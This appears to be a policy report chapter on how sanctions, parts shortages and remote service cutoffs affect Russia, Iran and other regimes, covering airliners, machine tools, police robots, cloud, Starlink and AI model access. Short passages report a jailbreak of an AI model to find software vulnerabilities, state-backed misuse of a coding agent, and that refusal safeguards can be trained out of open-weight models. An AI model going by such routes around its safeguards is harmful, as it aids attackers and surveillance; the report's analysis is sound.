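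JACDEC's data show about 30 deaths a year over the past decade, with no obvious jump after 2022. *The IAC Chairman took part in the meeting of the Public Council*, published by the Interstate Aviation Committee, reports that officials told the meeting only 2019 had fewer accidents than 2025 in a ten-year period, though the accidents of 2025 had more severe consequences. The worst, the crash of an An-24 in July, killed all 48 people on board. Investigators considered crew error the most likely cause, and the aircraft was Soviet-designed and nearly 50 years old, so the crash is weak evidence about the safety of Western jets without Western parts.

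### Passengers and the shortage of new aircraft

Russian airlines carried 111.7 million people in 2024, up 6 percent from 2023 (Interfax, 2025). The total fell to 108.9 million in 2025 (Interfax, *Russian airlines see overall passenger traffic fall 2.5%, domestic down 3.8%*, 2026). In the first ten months of 2026 the airlines carried 87.9 million, 5.6 percent fewer than a year earlier, and October alone was down 10.5 percent (ПРАЙМ, *Пассажиропоток российских авиакомпаний в январе-октябре снизился на 5,6%*, 2026). If the 5.6 percent decline held for the full year, the total would be near 103 million, well below the regulator's January forecast of 110.4 million.

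Officials blame wartime closures rather than the fleet, and Interfax (2026) quotes the transport minister, Andrei Nikitin, on closed airports in southern Russia and temporary airspace closures. But the pro-Kremlin newspaper Izvestia reported that a shrinking fleet had caused the fall in 2025, according to Russian Life's *Turbulence (and Cannibalization) for Russian Airlines* (2026). The two explanations are compatible, because airlines filled 89.5 percent of their seats in 2025 and so had little room to carry more people even where airports were open. Domestic traffic fell by 7.5 percent in the first ten months of 2026 while international traffic held steady, which could reflect airport closures, a decision to use scarce jets on more profitable routes, or both.

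New Russian aircraft have helped very little. The government planned to have 127 built between 2023 and 2025, but airlines had received only 13 by January 2026, RFE/RL reports. In 2022 Aeroflot agreed to buy more than 300 Russian-made aircraft by 2030. By April 2026 its chief executive expected it to take up to ten years for Russian aircraft to make up half of the fleet, according to ch-aviation's *Aeroflot expects 50% Russian-made fleet by 2036* (2026).

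One obstacle is that Russia's own airliners contained foreign parts. The Superjet's engine was a joint Russian-French product, and replacing it with a Russian one costs 2.1 to 2.3 billion roubles per aircraft (about $26 million to $28 million), according to Meduza's *Aeroflot fears Superjet fleet will shrink without state help replacing engines* (2026). Replacing the engines on all of the roughly 160 Superjets in operation would cost more than $4 billion. Industry sources also doubt that the factory can make enough engines.

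Airlines have therefore put ten mothballed Soviet-designed jets back into service. In October 2026, Euronews reported in *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* that Moscow had proposed leasing aircraft from Vietnam, along with their crews and maintenance. The aircraft would be Airbuses or Boeings, so the Vietnamese airlines would risk American secondary sanctions.

### Machine tools and industrial robots

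Russian factories have a similar problem with the machines that make parts. A computer-controlled machine tool moves a cutter along several axes at once. Its controller reads a program, drives a motor on each axis, and measures the position many times a second to correct errors. The best controllers come from a few companies, chiefly Siemens and Heidenhain of Germany and Fanuc of Japan. In 2022 these companies and leading toolmakers such as DMG Mori stopped normal sales and servicing in Russia.

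A machine tool already in a workshop does not need new software to keep making the same component. A failed circuit board, a worn spindle bearing or a lost calibration is a greater risk. Some German and Japanese machines contain a sensor that locks the controller if somebody moves the machine, and only the manufacturer can unlock it. This makes such machines harder to resell through third countries, but it does not affect a factory that leaves them in place.

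*Down the loophole* (Panov, 2026) names 27 European companies whose subsidiaries still supply Russia's military industry with goods that include lubricants, cutting tools, machine tools and machining centres. Their combined turnover from 2022 to 2025 exceeded 177 billion roubles (€1.62 billion). That figure covers many kinds of goods, so it doesn't show how many machines they delivered. Existing machines use up lubricants and cutting tools, so they need continuing supplies of both.

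By mid-2023, Chinese machines made up more than half of Russia's imports of computer-controlled machine tools by value, up from roughly an eighth before the invasion. Russian factories probably pay high prices for some of them, since the Chinese premium that Risinger and Hilgenstock measured was smallest for electronics. Chinese manufacturers depend on Japanese and German controllers for some of their most precise models, so Russia still relies partly on its original suppliers.

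Industrial robots are weaker evidence about the effect of sanctions because Russia had so few, around 20 per 10,000 industrial workers in 2023 against a world average of 162. In February 2024 Putin set a goal of joining the 25 most automated countries by 2030. Western and Japanese companies such as ABB and Fanuc had supplied many of the existing machines, and Chinese manufacturers are the obvious source of new ones. A regime that had replaced its riot police with robots would find it harder to lose its supplier than a factory that has always relied on human welders, because the regime could not easily go back to using people.

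### What a police robot would need from abroad

A robot that walks or drives through a city combines parts from several industries, and a sanctioned buyer would find some much easier to get than others.

| Part | Main sources | Supply to a sanctioned buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Joints: precision gears and bearings | Japan and China | They wear out with every step, and few companies make them accurately |
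| Motors | China, which also makes most of the magnets | Long-lasting, but often built for one model |
| Sensors: cameras, laser scanners, motion sensors | China; many of the chips inside are Japanese, European or American | Mostly ordinary commercial goods |
| Batteries | China, South Korea and Japan | They lose capacity with each charge and need regular replacement |
| Control chips | The United States, Europe and China | Simple chips are easy to buy, AI modules less so |
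| Software | The robot's maker, plus free programs and open-weight models | Existing copies keep working, but only the maker can easily repair its own code |

Evidence from Russia's drones suggests that simple control chips, cameras and radios would keep arriving. Joints are a greater worry. A small electric motor spins too fast and with too little force to move a leg directly, so each joint has a gearbox that reduces the speed and increases the force. If the gear teeth wear, the joint becomes loose and the robot can no longer place its foot where the software expects. Bearings wear too, and China was already sending Russia fewer of them in 2024 than before the war.

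A robot that used two full charges a day would need a new battery pack after about 16 months if each pack lasted 1,000 charges. Taking batteries from other robots would not help for long, since packs bought together and used equally wear out at about the same time. S7's A320neos had a similar problem because they shared the same faulty engine type. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, has been building a lithium-ion cell factory in Kaliningrad, which could reduce dependence on imported batteries if it works at full scale.

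Buying from a Russian brand would not necessarily end dependence on foreign suppliers. Sberbank showed Putin its humanoid robot, Green, in November 2025, but a robot assembled and programmed in Moscow can still have Chinese joints and batteries. Airlines flying the Russian-branded Superjet depended for years on French engine parts.

### Running robots to a lower standard

Evidence from aviation could overstate how badly robots fare without their makers' support. An airliner that loses power may kill more than a hundred people, so regulators ground aircraft on suspicion of a fault. Russia's regulator still enforces some limits, although experts told Novaya Gazeta Europe that it keeps lowering its standards because "there would be no planes to fly otherwise". In 2026 it grounded three of the charter airline Azur Air's nine aircraft after inspections found abnormal engine readings, according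 to Charter 97's *Russia's Largest Charter Airline Has A Third Of Its Fleet Out Of* (2026).

A government could use a patrol robot until it broke down, then send a truck to collect it. Some of the 130 airliners that stood idle in June 2026 could probably still have flown if the risk had been acceptable. A robot fleet with the same supply of parts could therefore keep a larger share of its machines at work.

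Ignoring an inspection date keeps a machine in use, but it does not fix a worn gear or a dead battery. Commanders would also have reason to care about faults in an armed robot, because a faulty one could shoot their own men or fail in front of a crowd.

Dealers have more to gain from finding spare parts for aircraft than for robots. If airlines spend about $1 billion a year on parts for 460 Western jets, that is roughly $2.2 million per jet, or about 4 percent of the $50 million price of a new one. A dealer can make good money by finding a single component. The same percentage for a $50,000 robot would be $2,000 a year, which might buy one battery. Robot models also change quickly, and there is no worldwide stock of old robots, built up over decades, to strip for parts. Buying whole replacements would often make more sense for cheap robots, but the regime would then depend on continued deliveries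 from the manufacturer's country, most likely China.

How often the regime used its robots would matter as much as its standards. Airlines earn money only when their aircraft fly, but a government could keep most of its riot-control robots in a warehouse, charge them occasionally and use them a few days a year. Their joints would hardly wear, so they might outlast several years of sanctions. Robots that replaced ordinary police patrols would walk for hours every day and need new parts almost from the start.

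## Cloud, satellite and AI services switched off from abroad

In a remote cutoff, a supplier disables a service or device from abroad after a customer has come to rely on it. This is the fastest way for a supplier state to disrupt a new regime, because the supplier still runs the services it rents out and can stop them within hours. Airliners and robots that lose their makers' support take months or years to wear out. The damage from a cutoff depends mainly on how soon the regime can find a replacement.

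### How a supplier switches off a customer

When an employee opens a document stored in the cloud, the provider's servers check the employee's account and issue a token, a temporary digital pass that the program presents with each later request. Microsoft's tokens usually last 60 to 90 minutes. The provider can disable the account without touching the customer's machines. Its servers then stop issuing tokens, and programs stop working as their existing tokens expire.

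Programs installed on the customer's own computers are harder to disable, though some regularly contact the maker's licence server. The subscription version of Microsoft Office, for example, must do so at least once every 30 days, or users can read and print documents but not edit them. Software bought outright usually keeps running, but without updates, newly discovered security holes stay open.

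A satellite terminal transmits its identity and position when it connects, which lets the operator refuse service to particular terminals, in particular areas or at particular speeds. AI models such as Claude or ChatGPT run in data centres that the supplier owns or rents. The customer sends and receives text, and has no copy of the model to use if the supplier cuts off access.

A chip embargo works much more slowly than a service cutoff. If a fraction *f* of a regime's accelerators fails each year and it cannot replace them, then after *t* years it has lost roughly *f* × *t*² / 2 years' worth of computing at full capacity. At a 5 percent failure rate, this loss takes about 17 months to equal that of a complete 19-day outage. But an embargo's losses keep growing, while a cutoff's losses end once the customer has another service.

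Five cutoffs since 2022 differed widely in notice and recovery.

| Cutoff | Who decided | Notice | What stopped | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and SAP in Russia, 2022–2024 | The companies, then the EU and the United States | Little for new sales, up to two years for existing cloud customers | Sales, support and updates, then cloud access | Years, and still incomplete |
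| Nayara Energy, India, 2025 | Microsoft, because of EU sanctions | None, according to Nayara | Email, Teams and access to stored data | Under two weeks, when Microsoft restored service |
| Israeli military intelligence unit, 2025 | Microsoft, after press reports | No known formal notice, but seven weeks of publicity | Some cloud storage and AI services | The unit reportedly moved its data beforehand |
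| Starlink terminals used by Russian troops, 2026 | SpaceX and Ukraine's government | A few days at most | Internet links for troops and drones | Partial within days, still incomplete after ten months |
| Anthropic's two newest models, 2026 | US Commerce Department | 90 minutes | Both models, for all users | 19 days, when Washington lifted its order |

### Russia's two years to leave Western software

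Russian organisations had the most time to prepare. In the first week of March 2022, Oracle and SAP, which make databases and business management software, announced that they were stopping operations or sales in Russia. Microsoft stopped new sales the same week, and Amazon stopped accepting new Russian cloud customers on 8 March.

Existing customers lost support and updates but often kept their software and cloud accounts. That changed after the EU banned the supply of business management and industrial design software to companies in Russia in December 2023. The transition period ended on 20 March 2024, and around that date Microsoft and SAP moved to close Russian companies' access to cloud products. Russian distributors reported similar restrictions by Amazon. In September 2024 an American ban on cloud services and technical support for the same kinds of software took effect.

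Russia had been trying to reduce its dependence since 2015, when it passed a law creating a register of domestic software that state agencies had to prefer. Progress was slow, and the digital ministry left Microsoft Teams only in 2021, at a cost of 487.7 million roubles, according to The Russia Program. In March 2022 a presidential decree barred government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, including banks, hospitals and power companies, from buying foreign software.

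Many of the Russian replacements do not work together, and only a small fraction of the programs on the register run on Russian operating systems. In a 2024 study by K2 Cyber Security, 30 percent of companies said replacing imports had in practice meant switching from Western to Chinese software.

The exit cost money and required years of work, but there is little sign that it stopped the state from governing. The software most useful for political control, such as Moscow's face recognition, already came from Russia and Belarus. A country with a smaller software industry would have fewer domestic replacements, though it might be able to buy Chinese ones within two years.

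### Microsoft's two cutoffs in 2025

Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian company, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara, which had almost no time to prepare. Nayara owns a refinery that processes 400,000 barrels of oil a day, about 8 percent of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The EU imposed the sanctions on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft held a 49.13 percent stake in Nayara, as WorldECR (2025) reports. Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law required Microsoft to suspend its services.

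Nayara's employees lost Outlook and Teams, and the company turned to the Indian provider Rediff for communications, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara also complained that it could not reach its own data despite having paid for its licences in full, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

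Nayara sued Microsoft in Delhi. Microsoft restored the services two days after the court issued notice, before the scheduled hearing. Nayara confirmed that its data was intact, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped, though Microsoft may also have changed its reading of the sanctions.

Losing email was a nuisance for Nayara, but it did not cause the cut in the refinery's output during these weeks. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

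India is a large market for Microsoft, and its courts can do the company real harm. A new regime in a small country would have less influence. It could threaten a supplier's local staff or property, but that would give other suppliers a reason to leave.

Microsoft's other cutoff that year is more relevant to AI-enabled regimes, because it involved a security service using rented computing for mass surveillance. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. No government had ordered it to.

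The Guardian reported that the unit had stored as much as 8,000 terabytes of recordings in a Dutch data centre, that it moved them out of the country before the cutoff, within days of the August article, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli official told reporters that the cutoff had not damaged the military's capabilities. Officials would have reason to say this even if it were false, but a unit with seven weeks to prepare could probably have avoided serious losses.

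Advance notice of a cutoff is especially valuable to a regime with a large archive, because the data takes so long to copy. Copying 8,000 terabytes over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second takes a little over a week. In 90 minutes, the same link could move less than 70 terabytes, under 1 percent of the total. A supplier that wants to deprive a regime of its surveillance records therefore has to cut off access before announcing it, and even that won't work if the regime keeps a second copy at home.

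The case also shows how little a cloud provider may know about its customers. After journalists described what the unit was doing, Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the unit's content. A regime whose officials did not talk to journalists might run surveillance on rented computing for years before its supplier found out.

### Starlink on the Russian side of the front

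Russian troops used Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, without being official customers. Kolomychenko (2026) explains in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?* that their terminals came through third countries and that front men registered them. In late 2025 Russian forces began attaching terminals to attack drones, which made the drones resistant to jamming and let operators steer them in real time.

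Kyiv and SpaceX agreed to stop Russian forces from using Starlink. By 31 January 2026 the service was blocking terminals in Ukraine that moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour, and on 2 February the defence minister announced that all unregistered devices would lose their connection, according to The Insider. Ukrainians registered their terminals through a military platform or a government website, and SpaceX disabled the rest. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), from the Polish research centre OSW, dates the main cutoff to 5 February, while the Institute for the Study of War gives 1 February.

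Frontline infantry and drone crews lost the most, while command posts further back could use cables or fixed satellite dishes. In the second half of February, Ukraine took more territory than it lost for the first time since 2023, according to The Moscow Times' *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia’s War Effort?* (2026). The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Stupak considers the loss of Starlink one of several causes. Another complication is that on 10 February Russia's own censor began slowing Telegram, a messaging app that many units used to share coordinates and drone footage. The authorities agreed, however, to postpone the restrictions in the war zone.

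Kolomychenko expected inconvenience and inefficiency but not a collapse of command. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* likewise found that the cutoff was already reducing Russia's ability to hit distant supply vehicles but was unlikely to end its attacks on Ukrainian logistics.

Russia had partial replacements within days. On 9 February an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister reported mass deliveries of terminals for Russia's Yamal and Express satellites. These satellites are geostationary, orbiting about 36,000 kilometres up, so a drone's picture and the operator's reply take about half a second in total to travel. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers about 20 metres in that time. Starlink's satellites are only about 550 kilometres up, so the delay is far shorter.

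Troops also built chains of modems and relay stations, sometimes only two kilometres apart. A source quoted by CEPA, an American think tank, called these chains difficult to operate. Ukrainian drones attacked people installing antennas on high structures. Ukraine's counterintelligence service reported that Russia was recruiting Ukrainians to register terminals, but Stupak pointed out that SpaceX could still see when a terminal was on the Russian side of the front.

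Building a similar satellite network takes much longer. Stupak had expected Russia to find a large-scale technical solution in about three months. The Russian company Bureau 1440 launched the first 16 satellites of its Rassvet network on 23 March 2026. By the end of July, nearly six months after the cutoff, Ukrainian military intelligence had recorded Russian forces using them for "several hours" (Rozouvan, *Ukraine's defence intelligence says Russian forces used Rassvet satellites for “several hours”*).

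In November, Ukrainian intelligence said that Russia was already using Rassvet satellites for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*). Russia launched a third batch of satellites on 3 December, according to Zayakin (2026, *The "Dawn" of Putin*). However, Gutterman reports in *Russia's Starlink Rival Faces Problems In Orbit And Threats On The Ground* that faulty satellites and a shortage of ground terminals could leave Moscow waiting years for a full replacement for Starlink.

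Few new regimes could launch their own satellites. But a government that mainly wants to control its cities needs Starlink less than an army at the front does, because cameras and police stations can use cables and mobile networks. A satellite cutoff would matter more if the regime were also fighting rebels in remote areas.

Ukraine's own forces later faced a milder cutoff. In mid-October 2026, drones using Starshield, SpaceX's military service, began losing their connections at speeds above 160 kilometres an hour, and a day later at speeds above 60 to 80, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). The restrictions came without warning and forced troops to cancel missions (The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*). Ukraine's defence minister announced on 24 October that full service had returned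 (CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink*).

Unnamed sources in Western media attributed the restrictions to the Trump administration, which was in a dispute with President Volodymyr Zelensky, but Washington's role is unconfirmed. The episode shows that a supplier can reduce a service in steps and restore it quickly, which is not possible with a chip embargo.

### The American order of June 2026

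On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two AI models, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

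Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to the company cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Companies that used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access, but Anthropic's older models kept working.

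The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

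As conditions of the restoration, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on its procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The government did not publish it at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular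 Chinese buyers, but never to bar all foreigners from a product.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe this order as the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. The United States had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of software hosted there as an export. The order therefore gave Washington a precedent for cutting off a regime's AI services without passing a new law, making a public announcement or stopping a shipment.

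However, an order like this would be poorly targeted as a measure against a foreign government. It shut out everyone, including allies and Americans. Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, called export controls "very poorly suited" to the purpose. An order against one country would be simpler to apply, because a provider can sort customers by billing address and network location without checking each person's nationality.

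Even then, some users would get through. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the group worked through ordinary commercial accounts. A small team of hackers can hide this way more easily than a ministry that sends millions of citizens' records to the same model every day.

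The 19-day outage is also a poor guide to how long a hostile cutoff would last. Nobody had to build a replacement, because Washington and Anthropic both wanted to settle the matter. Customers could use older models during the outage, but a sanctioned regime would probably lose access to those too.

### Local hosting, other providers and old software

A government that fears a cutoff can run its services in its own data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state would need to spend tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars to build enough domestic capacity to run AI models for government and critical infrastructure. Training a leading model costs far more, and they consider it out of reach for nearly every country except the United States and China.

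A regime that owns its data centres can still depend on foreign companies. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, found that about 70 percent of national AI projects involved a foreign partner and that four-fifths of those partners were American. The chips come from abroad, and some may in future transmit their location to the maker. If a regime seizes a foreign-owned data centre, the owner may also be able to lock the software it depends on.

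Changing provider is quicker when the service is widely available. Nayara found another email supplier within days, but Russia found nothing equal to Starlink. Switching helps only if a different government controls the new provider. A regime that moved from Microsoft to Amazon after American sanctions would lose its new service too, because Amazon is subject to the same sanctions.

Stockpiling software means storing installation files, permanent licences and copies of all data within the country before a cutoff. This suits databases and office programs, which change slowly, but the stored software becomes easier to attack as its security holes become public. Satellite links and AI models that run only in the supplier's data centres cannot be stockpiled.

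These precautions give supplier states a reason to use cutoffs sparingly. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. They also draw on Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's distinction between the power to cut others off from a network and the power to observe what passes through it. If a regime moves to its own servers, the supplier state loses both powers.

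A cutoff without notice would do the most damage to a new regime in its first weeks. Rulers who have just seized power inherit the previous government's accounts, but may not yet have copied its data or hired people who can run its systems. However, the cutoff could also stop hospitals and pension offices from working, and leave officials who oppose the coup with fewer ways to communicate.

### Chinese models on Russian clouds

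Open-weight models are the most important way around an AI cutoff, because a customer who has downloaded the files does not need an account. In late 2024 the Russian bank T-Bank released two language models, T-lite and T-Pro. It made them by taking Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and training it further on Russian books, web pages, code and the bank's own data. T-Pro 2.0 uses the newer Qwen 3. The Russia Program reports that, by T-Bank's estimate, building on an existing model saves up to 90 percent of the cost of training one from scratch.

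Yandex and Sberbank have reportedly built some of their models in a similar way. Their customers also use Chinese models directly. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed only 54 percent of the tokens (the fragments into which language models divide text) on Yandex AI Studio, its platform for businesses. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia*, which relays figures the companies gave Kommersant, puts the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek at 21.2 and 13.5 percent respectively.

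Another 7.5 percent went through GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from the American company OpenAI. Russian companies can keep using it whatever Washington decides.

Growth was even faster on other platforms. Use of Chinese models on MWS Cloud, owned by the telecoms company MTS, was 11 times as high in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, or about 22 times as high per month. Cloud.ru reported an 18-fold rise in total token use in less than eight months and attributed a significant part of demand to Chinese models. These figures come from the sellers and cover business customers, so they do not show what the police or security services use.

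Sanctions are only one reason for the shift. Chinese models are cheap, their quality has approached that of American ones, and businesses in many other countries have adopted them too. They are also easier for Russians to pay for, because many Western companies do not officially operate in Russia. A new regime could use the same models from its first day, with documentation and software that thousands of other users had already tested.

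Open-weight models also give a government more freedom than rented ones, because the supplier cannot see the questions and users can train away the safeguards that make a model refuse some requests. The models still reflect their makers' politics. DeepSeek's models, for example, follow the Chinese Communist Party's line on sensitive topics, though further training could change some of those answers.

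### What open weights do not provide

A downloaded model still needs chips to run. The main requirement is memory, because the accelerators must hold all of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. T-Pro 2.0 has about 32 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 32 gigabytes, which fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100.

The largest open-weight models are much more demanding. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes:

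2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or at least 18 H100s

That means three servers with eight accelerators each. An AI server costs at least $1 million in Russia, so one working copy would cost at least $3 million, and serving many officials at once would require more copies. A sanctioned government could afford this for its intelligence service, but it might have to give most of its offices a smaller model.

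Access to later versions is uncertain, because Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot could stop publishing them, by choice or on Beijing's orders. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that governments which treat Chinese models as insurance against Washington are exposed if China's interests change, for example after someone uses a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets. They advise keeping copies of the weights and the capacity to run them, rather than relying on the models remaining available to download.

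A model that can sort complaints, summarise intercepted messages or draft official letters this year can still do so in five years. Operators can give it recent documents to fill gaps in its knowledge, and they can train it further on a small cluster. Losing access to new versions might therefore matter little for routine administration and surveillance.

It matters more for defending computer systems. In July 2026 British and American government testers had Kimi K3, the most capable open-weight model at the time, attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest of the American models. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get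 less help. But a foreign intelligence agency might have similar access, and a regime that relied on an ageing open-weight model would have to protect its police databases and camera networks against attackers with much better tools.

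## Iran and North Korea: decades under sanctions

Iran and North Korea have not been able to buy Western computers freely at any time since modern AI appeared, whereas Russia could do so for about thirty years before 2022. The United States has restricted trade with North Korea since 1950. It first imposed sanctions on Iran in 1979 and banned nearly all trade with it in 1995.

The United Nations added its own sanctions on both countries in 2006 and later greatly broadened those on North Korea. In December 2017 the Security Council banned sales to North Korea of machinery and electrical equipment, customs categories that include computers, cameras and chips. China voted for the ban but has remained North Korea's main source of such goods.

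The UN lifted most of its sanctions on Iran in January 2016 under the nuclear deal, but Britain, France and Germany triggered their return in late September 2025. The restored measures mainly concern nuclear work, missiles, arms and named companies, and Russia and China refuse to recognise them. American rules already banned the sale of accelerators to Iran, so the UN measures probably changed little for AI hardware, beyond giving banks and shippers another reason to avoid Iranian customers. War followed within months, so any effect is hard to isolate.

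### Iran's supercomputer and its smuggled accelerators

Simorgh, a supercomputer that Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran unveiled in May 2021, is the best-documented large computer in Iran. HPCwire (2021) reports that it cost about $4.5 million and, citing the state news agency, that its speed is one petaflop, or 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Supercomputer speeds normally refer to high-precision arithmetic, at which an H100 peaks at about 0.067 petaflops. The combined peak speed of fifteen H100s, or about two ordinary AI servers, would therefore match Simorgh's reported speed.

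Iran's Simorgh supercomputer was about 12 times as fast as the machine the same team had built in 2011, according to Telecommunication Infrastructure Company's *Iran inaugurates national “Simorgh” supercomputer*. The top speed of the world's supercomputers rose roughly 40-fold over the same decade, so Iran fell further behind. Iran Times cites a comparison that put Simorgh at less than 0.25 percent of the leading machine's capacity.

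Iran acknowledged importing some of the hardware but did not say where it came from. Data Center Dynamics spotted what looked like Schneider APC equipment in blurry photographs and concluded that this and the American chips must have come through the black market. That is a reasonable inference from the sanctions, but nobody has published records tracing the sales.

Even less is known about Iran's AI accelerators. In January 2025 developers demonstrated a national AI platform, which runs on graphics processors, to Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, Iran International reported. That August, Vice-President Hossein Afshin said the equipment for a national "GPU farm" was ready and would start up in early October, according to ANA's *VP* (2025). Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* added that the launch might be slightly delayed "due to the country's circumstances".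 Neither report gives the number or type of processors.

Iranian buyers have searched grey markets for Nvidia chips and paid three times the world price, according to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* (2025). Russian buyers pay about twice the American price for AI servers. Other technology reaches Iran through people with access to Western companies. *Iranian-born engineer convicted in US of exporting technology to Iran* (Raymond, 2026) describes a Boston case in which an engineer conspired to send technology with possible uses in military drones to an Iranian company that supplied the Revolutionary Guards. The case did not involve accelerators, and one conviction is little evidence of how much technology gets through.

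Iran's AI budget suggests it could afford few accelerators. Officials had talked of investing $20 billion but earmarked only $115 million, The National reports. If an AI server costs about $475,000 in the United States and three times that in Iran, the $115 million would buy about 80 servers, or 640 accelerators. At American prices it would buy about 1,900 accelerators, so the mark-up would reduce the number Iran could buy by two-thirds. Even 1,900 would be less than half a percent of the United Arab Emirates' yearly allowance of 500,000.

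Sanctions also block Iran's access to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst quoted by The National, adds that Iran has plenty of oil and gas but lacks the stable electricity, modern grid and cooling equipment that large data centres need. Young AI specialists are also leaving the country. Sanctions have probably made both problems worse by discouraging investment, though poor management and political repression would have caused trouble even without them.

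### The bombing of Sharif University

On 6 April 2026, during the American and Israeli war on Iran, an airstrike hit the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The strike destroyed servers and decades of research data, according to Sharif University of Technology (2026). The university was a key partner in the national AI platform, and The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that the centre supported it. The United States, the European Union and Britain had already sanctioned the university over alleged links to military and nuclear work, according to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026).

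Azattyk's *Ирандагы Шариф университети согуштан 48 млн долларга зыян тартканын билдирди* reported in June that the university's president put its war damage at about $48.8 million. That figure covers far more than computers, and no public account lists the accelerators that the strike destroyed.

Figures for the whole country are less reliable. Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026) reports losses of more than 33 trillion tomans at 44 institutions and converts this to $1.9 billion. That implies a rate of about 17,000 tomans to the dollar, but the open-market rate was well above 100,000 by early 2026, so the true dollar figure may be several times lower.

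Bombs did this damage, as with Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, while sanctions make the repairs slower and more expensive. The state still survived the loss of the servers. On 30 November 2026 it was threatening to hit American companies' data centres across the Middle East if the United States resumed its attacks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*.

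### How Iran polices its citizens

Little of Iran's known surveillance depends on advanced AI. UN investigators reported in March 2025 on Nazer, a phone app that lets police and vetted members of the public report women who break the compulsory headscarf rules. Users can enter a vehicle's number plate and the place, date and time, according to AccessWDUN. The police then look up the owner, text them a warning and may impound the car. A list of every number plate in Iran would fit on a laptop, so the app depends mainly on people willing to inform on others.

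The police later extended Nazer to ambulances, taxis and public transport (Al-Monitor, 2025). In April 2024 the authorities also began flying drones over Tehran and southern Iran to look for women without headscarves, according to Iran International. Investigators believe the authorities use road cameras for this too. The investigators found face-recognition software at the entrance of Amirkabir University, which houses the Simorgh supercomputer, but comparing faces with a list of students takes only an ordinary computer.

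The investigators concluded that the state increasingly relies on vigilantes. The Journal's *Iran increasingly electronically surveils women looking for headscarf violations, UN report warns* quotes their finding that the state presents enforcement as a civic duty. Some women still go out without headscarves, though they risk losing their cars.

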